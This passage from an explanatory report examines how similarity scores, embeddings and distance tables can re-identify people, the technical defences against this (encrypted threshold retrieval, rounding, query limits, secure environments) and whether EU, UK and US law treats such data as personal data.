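Narasimhan's examples use CKKS, an encryption scheme that calculates with approximate numbers and adds small errors. Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that someone who sees both the encrypted and decrypted results can recover the secret key from these errors. The usual remedy is to add more noise before releasing the result.

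Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *GoldenRetriever*, hide the scores and the selection from the search server. The user encrypts the query, and the server calculates an encrypted score for every document. Ranking encrypted scores took more than 10,000 seconds per query, so they select every document whose score is above a threshold instead:

1. The server turns each encrypted score into a number close to 1 if it is above the threshold and close to 0 otherwise. It can only add and multiply, so it uses a polynomial that approximates this decision.
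2. A second polynomial, 35x⁴ − 84x⁵ + 70x⁶ − 20x⁷, moves these numbers much closer to exactly 0 or 1. An error of 0.02 shrinks to about 0.000006.
3. The server multiplies every word in each document by that document's number. Words are stored as whole numbers up to 60,000, so the remaining error is below one half and rounding removes it.
4. The server returns all the documents, and those it didn't select contain only zeros.

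Because the server always returns every document in encrypted form, its operator cannot tell which ones the search selected. The SAGE attack groups records that appear together in results, so it would not work here. The drawbacks are that each answer grows with the size of the collection and that a threshold may select too many documents or none.

This design protects the person who searches but not the people in the collection. The server stores the documents unencrypted, and a second server, which runs the language model, holds the key and reads the selected documents. Gao and colleagues explicitly state that they do not aim to protect the collection. A hospital that wants to keep its records from a cloud company would have to encrypt the records too, which adds computation to every comparison.

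Some defences change the stored embeddings instead, in case someone steals them. They may add noise or multiply every embedding by a secret number. According to *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the noise must be small to keep searches useful, and the multiplication gives no protection because an attacker can scale the embeddings back to length 1. Their method uses a language model to write questions that each document answers, and stores the embeddings of those questions. An attacker who inverts an embedding then recovers a question rather than the document. But a question such as "Which drugs help a teenager with this rare heart defect?" could still point to one patient, and Feng and colleagues measured the recovery of words, not whether people could be identified.

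### Rounding, shorter answers and query limits

Rounding is easy to apply, and its advantage over noise is that repeating a query always gives the same result. It helps most when an attacker has few scores, and does little to protect a matrix of them. For example, 1,000 records that vary mostly in 50 directions have only about 50,000 unknown numbers but 499,500 pairwise scores. Rounding those scores to one decimal causes errors of about 0.03, which an attacker could reduce to about 0.01, by the same rule of thumb as for noisy distances. An attacker who can choose the queries can also search for the points where the rounded value changes, as was possible on Bumble.

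Hiding the scores makes an attacker send roughly 20 times as many queries, but people reading the search results may lose almost no useful information. At Great Ormond Street, the ten best matches had such similar scores that clinicians learned very little from them beyond the order.

Most services limit queries per user, but an attacker with several accounts or colleagues can get around that. A limit on how often each record appears in results would be harder to avoid, because an attacker targeting one person needs that person's record to appear repeatedly. The service could also alert someone when a record reaches the limit. Some patients will resemble many others and reach it through ordinary use, so the hospital would have to decide whether to hide their records or review the searches.

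### Controlled access

A secure research environment lets researchers work with exact distances on the data holder's computers. They cannot bring in a list of named people or an encoder, and someone checks what they take out. This removes most of what Kroll's attacker needs without distorting the data. It takes more of researchers' time, and the holder must pay for the computers and the checks. It does not stop a researcher from recognising a neighbour or memorising a few distinctive numbers, as Culnane and colleagues pointed out about the similarity scores at the Office for National Statistics.

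Several hospitals that need a joint result may not need a shared environment. For many statistical models, each hospital can encrypt its own part of a sum, and the hospitals decrypt only the total. Narasimhan used this method to look for genes related to survival among 235 patients at three simulated sites, and it selected the same 39 gene measurements as an analysis of the combined data. Distances between patients at different hospitals can't be split into separate parts like this, because each distance depends on both patients' records.

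For the four kinds of release, these protections fit as follows:

| Release | Protection that fits best | Main cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table of pairwise distances | Secure environment; for homes, Lipschitz masking tested with a simulated attack | Slower access, or distorted long distances | Recognition from memory, or a better attack on the masking |
| Scores for every stored record | A short list instead of all the scores | Users can't analyse the whole collection | Attackers can still collect information over many queries |
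| Ranked neighbours with scores | Hide the scores and limit how often each record appears | Some records may become unavailable | Comparisons between neighbours |
| Neighbours without scores | Limits per record; hidden selection if an outside company runs the server | Much slower searches | Users still see the records themselves |

Differential privacy is missing from the table because no tested setting both protected people well and left the scores useful. The method works much better if the holder publishes the result of an analysis instead of the distances. Suppose a company wants to check a face-recognition model for bias and needs the average similarity among 1,000 photographs of older women. Replacing one photograph changes 999 of the 499,500 scores by at most 2 each, so the average moves by at most 0.004. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise added to the average has a standard deviation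 of 0.02, which is small enough for a useful comparison with other groups.

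## Does data protection law treat such scores as personal data?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers only personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A hospital needs a legal basis to share personal data, and patients have rights over their data. Information is anonymous, and therefore outside the law, only if nobody can identify the person by means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

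In its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) splits this test in two, asking whether the information relates to a person and whether someone can identify that person. The EDPB is where the national authorities that enforce the GDPR agree on how to interpret it.

Distances and scores usually relate to people. For example, the distance between Anna's and Ben's homes is a fact about both of them. An embedding can also relate to a person, even though it looks like a meaningless list of numbers. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) makes clear that encoded information can relate to a person even if the link isn't immediately apparent.

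Under the draft guidelines, identifying a person means distinguishing them from others, with or without a name, in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. An advertising company that recognises a returning visitor by their browser settings has identified that visitor. By the same reasoning, someone who links two unnamed brain scans to one patient may have identified the patient, depending on what the link allows them to do.

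Scores can count as anonymous if the risk of identification is insignificant in practice, even if it is not zero. Assessing that risk involves considering cost, time, available technology and outside information. Legal prohibitions also count, unless there is evidence that people ignore them. A contract that forbids re-identification carries less weight, and the EDPB accepts it only as a supplement to technical protection. The EDPB also cautions against arguing that nobody would be motivated to identify the people in a file.

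### The answer can depend on who holds the data

In 2017, an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), wound up the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It later invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation, and sent 1,104 of their comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Each comment carried a code instead of its author's name, and only the SRB could link the codes to names. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive the comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed, but a lower court annulled that decision.

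According to the EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (September 2025), data with names replaced by codes is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. It remains personal for a sender who can identify the people, but may be anonymous for a recipient who can't. The court set aside the lower court's ruling and sent the case back.

The full judgment, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces, sets two conditions for this. Deloitte must be unable to undo the coding and unable to identify the authors in other ways, such as cross-checking with other data. Kroll's attack is a form of cross-checking, so a holder can't rely only on the absence of names.

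The Court also said that if a recipient passes the data on and can't rule out that the next organisation has reasonable means of identifying people, the data is personal for that transfer and for whatever the next organisation does with it.

If a hospital sends a similarity matrix to a university that has neither the encoder nor photographs of named patients, the matrix may be anonymous for the university. But if the university gives it to a company that has both, the university is sharing personal data. Under the EDPB's draft, the matrix is personal data from the start if the university only analyses it on the hospital's instructions, because the hospital's knowledge then counts as the university's too.

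The hospital must still tell its patients that the university will receive their data, even if the university can't identify them. The Court assessed the duty to inform people about recipients from the SRB's point of view at the time it collected the data, so the SRB had to mention Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

The EDPB had supported the EDPS in court, warning that the lower court's approach would let organisations share and publish coded data without restriction. Its January 2025 draft guidelines on pseudonymisation also treated coded data as personal even when someone else holds the information needed to identify people. Its 2026 draft guidelines on anonymisation follow the Court instead. The public could comment on them until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). The final version will replace a 2014 opinion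 (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026).

### A published distance table

The draft guidelines set out three criteria, and data that meets all of them counts as anonymous:

- **No Record Isolation:** no combination of values in the data belongs to only one person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can connect a record to other data about the same person.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to learn something specific about a person that they couldn't have learned from general knowledge.

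A table of exact distances between homes would probably fail all three tests. In a file of 1,000 people, each person's row contains 999 distances to others, and almost no two people have the same row unless they live at the same address. Kroll's attack links rows to named people, and lateration from a few known records reveals where the others live.

Data that fails a criterion can still be anonymous, but the holder has to assess whether anyone who might obtain it could identify people by reasonable means. The EDPB gives the example of a research institute with a table of patients' sex, year of birth, shortened postcode and diagnosis. Someone who knew that Anna was in the table could find her diagnosis, but the institute keeps the table under strict security and concludes that her friends and relatives are very unlikely to see it. A holder who publishes a table can't make that argument, because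 friends and relatives can read it.

Kroll's attack needs people who are in both files, so the risk may be insignificant for a small sample of a whole country, but not for patients with a rare illness in one region. A dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it, so even an attack that works only on the easiest record, like the one by Giannella and colleagues, makes it personal data.

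An attack can succeed without always being right, but the attacker must be confident enough in a result to act on it. For example, the EDPB does not count an attack as successful if the attacker infers the salaries of a large organisation's employees but gets only one right and cannot tell which. Kroll's attack with little noise clearly succeeds, because 98% of its matches were correct. With the strongest noise, about 60% were correct, and under the EDPB's approach, whether that is enough depends on the circumstances. The EDPB also warns that holders will typically find it difficult to tell whether errors are large enough to prevent linkage.

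Whether a similarity matrix is personal data depends largely on who can access the encoder. If anyone can buy it, access to it is clearly a reasonable means of identification. If a hospital trained its own encoder, the matrix may be anonymous for outsiders for now. But the EDPB points out that anonymous data can become personal again when technology improves or new information becomes available, and a leaked encoder would be new information. The hospital could then restrict access to a matrix on its own computers, but it couldn't recall a published one.

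### Scores from a search service

The operator of a face-matching or similar-patient service usually knows whose records it stores, so the scores are personal data for the operator. Whether they are personal data for a user depends on the query. A user who submits a named woman's photograph and receives a near-perfect score learns that she is probably in the collection. That score is personal data for the user, even if the service never returns a name. The EDPB gives a similar example, in which someone infers from supposedly anonymous data that a man called Alex belongs to a rowing club.

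The draft guidelines also cover what people can infer by querying data, so the holder has to consider everything a user could collect over time, even if a single score for an unnamed record may reveal nothing about anyone's identity. Rahimi and colleagues recovered a face embedding from about 50 exact scores, given the encoder. A technical limit on queries therefore supports the holder's case that the scores are not personal data better than terms of service that forbid such attacks. The EDPB also includes dishonest employees among the possible attackers, so keeping out the public may not be enough.

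### A model trained on personal records

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a discussion paper that a large language model contains no personal data, because it stores only mathematical relationships between fragments of text. The EDPB took a stricter view that December. In *Opinion 28/2024*, it concluded that a model trained on personal data is not anonymous in all cases, so authorities must examine each one. Two things must be very unlikely for every person in the training data:

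1. Someone extracts personal data about them directly from the model.
2. Someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether intentionally or not.

The assessment can be stricter for a model that anyone can download than for one that only employees can use. Authorities should check whether the developer tested the model against known attacks, such as membership inference and reconstruction of training data. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. If the developer can't document effective measures, an authority can find a breach of the GDPR for that reason alone.

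The test covers every person in the training data, so a low average risk is not enough. A medical model like those Knolle and colleagues tested could fail it because of a few patients with unusual data.

But the test covers only the people whose data trained the model. The brain-scan tests suggest that an encoder could be anonymous while the embeddings it produces for other people are personal data. Even if a developer proves that the model has memorised nobody, the embeddings, distances or scores that a hospital calculates with it could still be personal data.

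### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't identify the person itself, even if someone else could. It also wouldn't become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person, which goes further than the SRB judgment. In the earlier example, the university could pass the similarity matrix to a company that has the encoder, and the matrix would be personal data for the company but not for the university.

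The proposal is not law, and the change to the definition has lost support. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council wants to keep the existing definition and add rules on pseudonymisation. The EDPB and the EDPS also opposed the change in a joint opinion. The EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

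Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after the European Parliament agrees on its own position. In *Ranking* (2026), the campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members proposed to the package's privacy rules. In December 2026, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its talks because of disagreements within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. The existing definition therefore still applies, but Parliament could vote to change it.

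### Tests in the UK and the United States

The UK kept the GDPR's definition of personal data after leaving the EU. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends testing a release against a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone and starts without prior knowledge. The intruder can use the internet, libraries and public records and ask people questions, but has no specialist skills such as hacking and doesn't commit crimes.

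Kroll's attack may have seemed too specialised for a motivated intruder in 2014. Today, a language model could help them write the program, and many named people's addresses are public. An intruder could also buy access to a commercial encoder, but not to one that a hospital keeps to itself. The motivated intruder test is weakest against people who know someone in the data, because it assumes no prior knowledge. A holder who applies only this test would miss an attack by a survey respondent who recognises their own row and uses it to locate a neighbour.

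The ICO's position on shared data resembles the Court's. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, under the ICO's guidance data may be effectively anonymous for a recipient who has no means of re-identifying people and isn't reasonably likely to obtain any. Unlike the SRB judgment, the guidance doesn't explicitly address whether the sender must still tell people about the transfer.

In the United States, the health-privacy rule under HIPAA, a 1996 law, applies to doctors, hospitals, insurers and companies working for them, but not to a dating app or a typical face-matching company. The rule offers two ways to de-identify health data.

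Under the Safe Harbor method, the holder removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most geographic details smaller than a state, and all dates more exact than the year. The holder must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify a person. This method would have removed the date of birth and full postcode that Sweeney used to identify Governor Weld. It doesn't clearly cover distances, because a distance between two homes is neither an address nor a postcode. The last category on the list is any other unique identifying characteristic, but it is unclear whether a row of distances is one. Face and voice embeddings are more clearly covered, because the list includes biometric identifiers. Under the US health department's guidance, merely knowing about published re-identification methods is not actual knowledge, so a hospital that had read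 Kroll's paper could still use Safe Harbor.

Under the Expert Determination method, a statistical expert must conclude and document that there is only a very small risk that the expected recipient could identify someone, alone or by combining the data with other reasonably available information. This method suits distances better because the expert can simulate an attack on the actual table, as Kroll and Schnell did with their masked distances. The rule sets no numerical threshold for "very small".

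The table shows how the tests would probably treat the three things an attacker may need:

| | EU | UK motivated intruder | US Expert Determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder | Could anyone who may receive the data get it? | Can a member of the public get it legally? | Could the expected recipient get it? |
| Named records | Public lists, and what relatives or neighbours know | Public records, and answers to the intruder's questions | Reasonably available information |
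| Queries | Everything users, including dishonest employees, could collect | Everything the public could collect | Everything the expected recipient could collect |

### Have regulators ruled on embeddings or scores?

In September 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million. Clearview had collected billions of photographs from the internet and converted the faces into embeddings, so that its customers could search for a person by photograph. The authority treated the embeddings as biometric data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most other data. But Clearview also kept the photographs and the web addresses where it had found them, which made it easy to identify people.

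It is harder to say how a regulator would treat embeddings from a general encoder, which has not learned to tell people apart, or scores released without the underlying records. The SRB case concerned written comments, and *Opinion 28/2024* covers models rather than their outputs. It is unclear whether any regulator has ruled on a distance table or similarity matrix released on its own.
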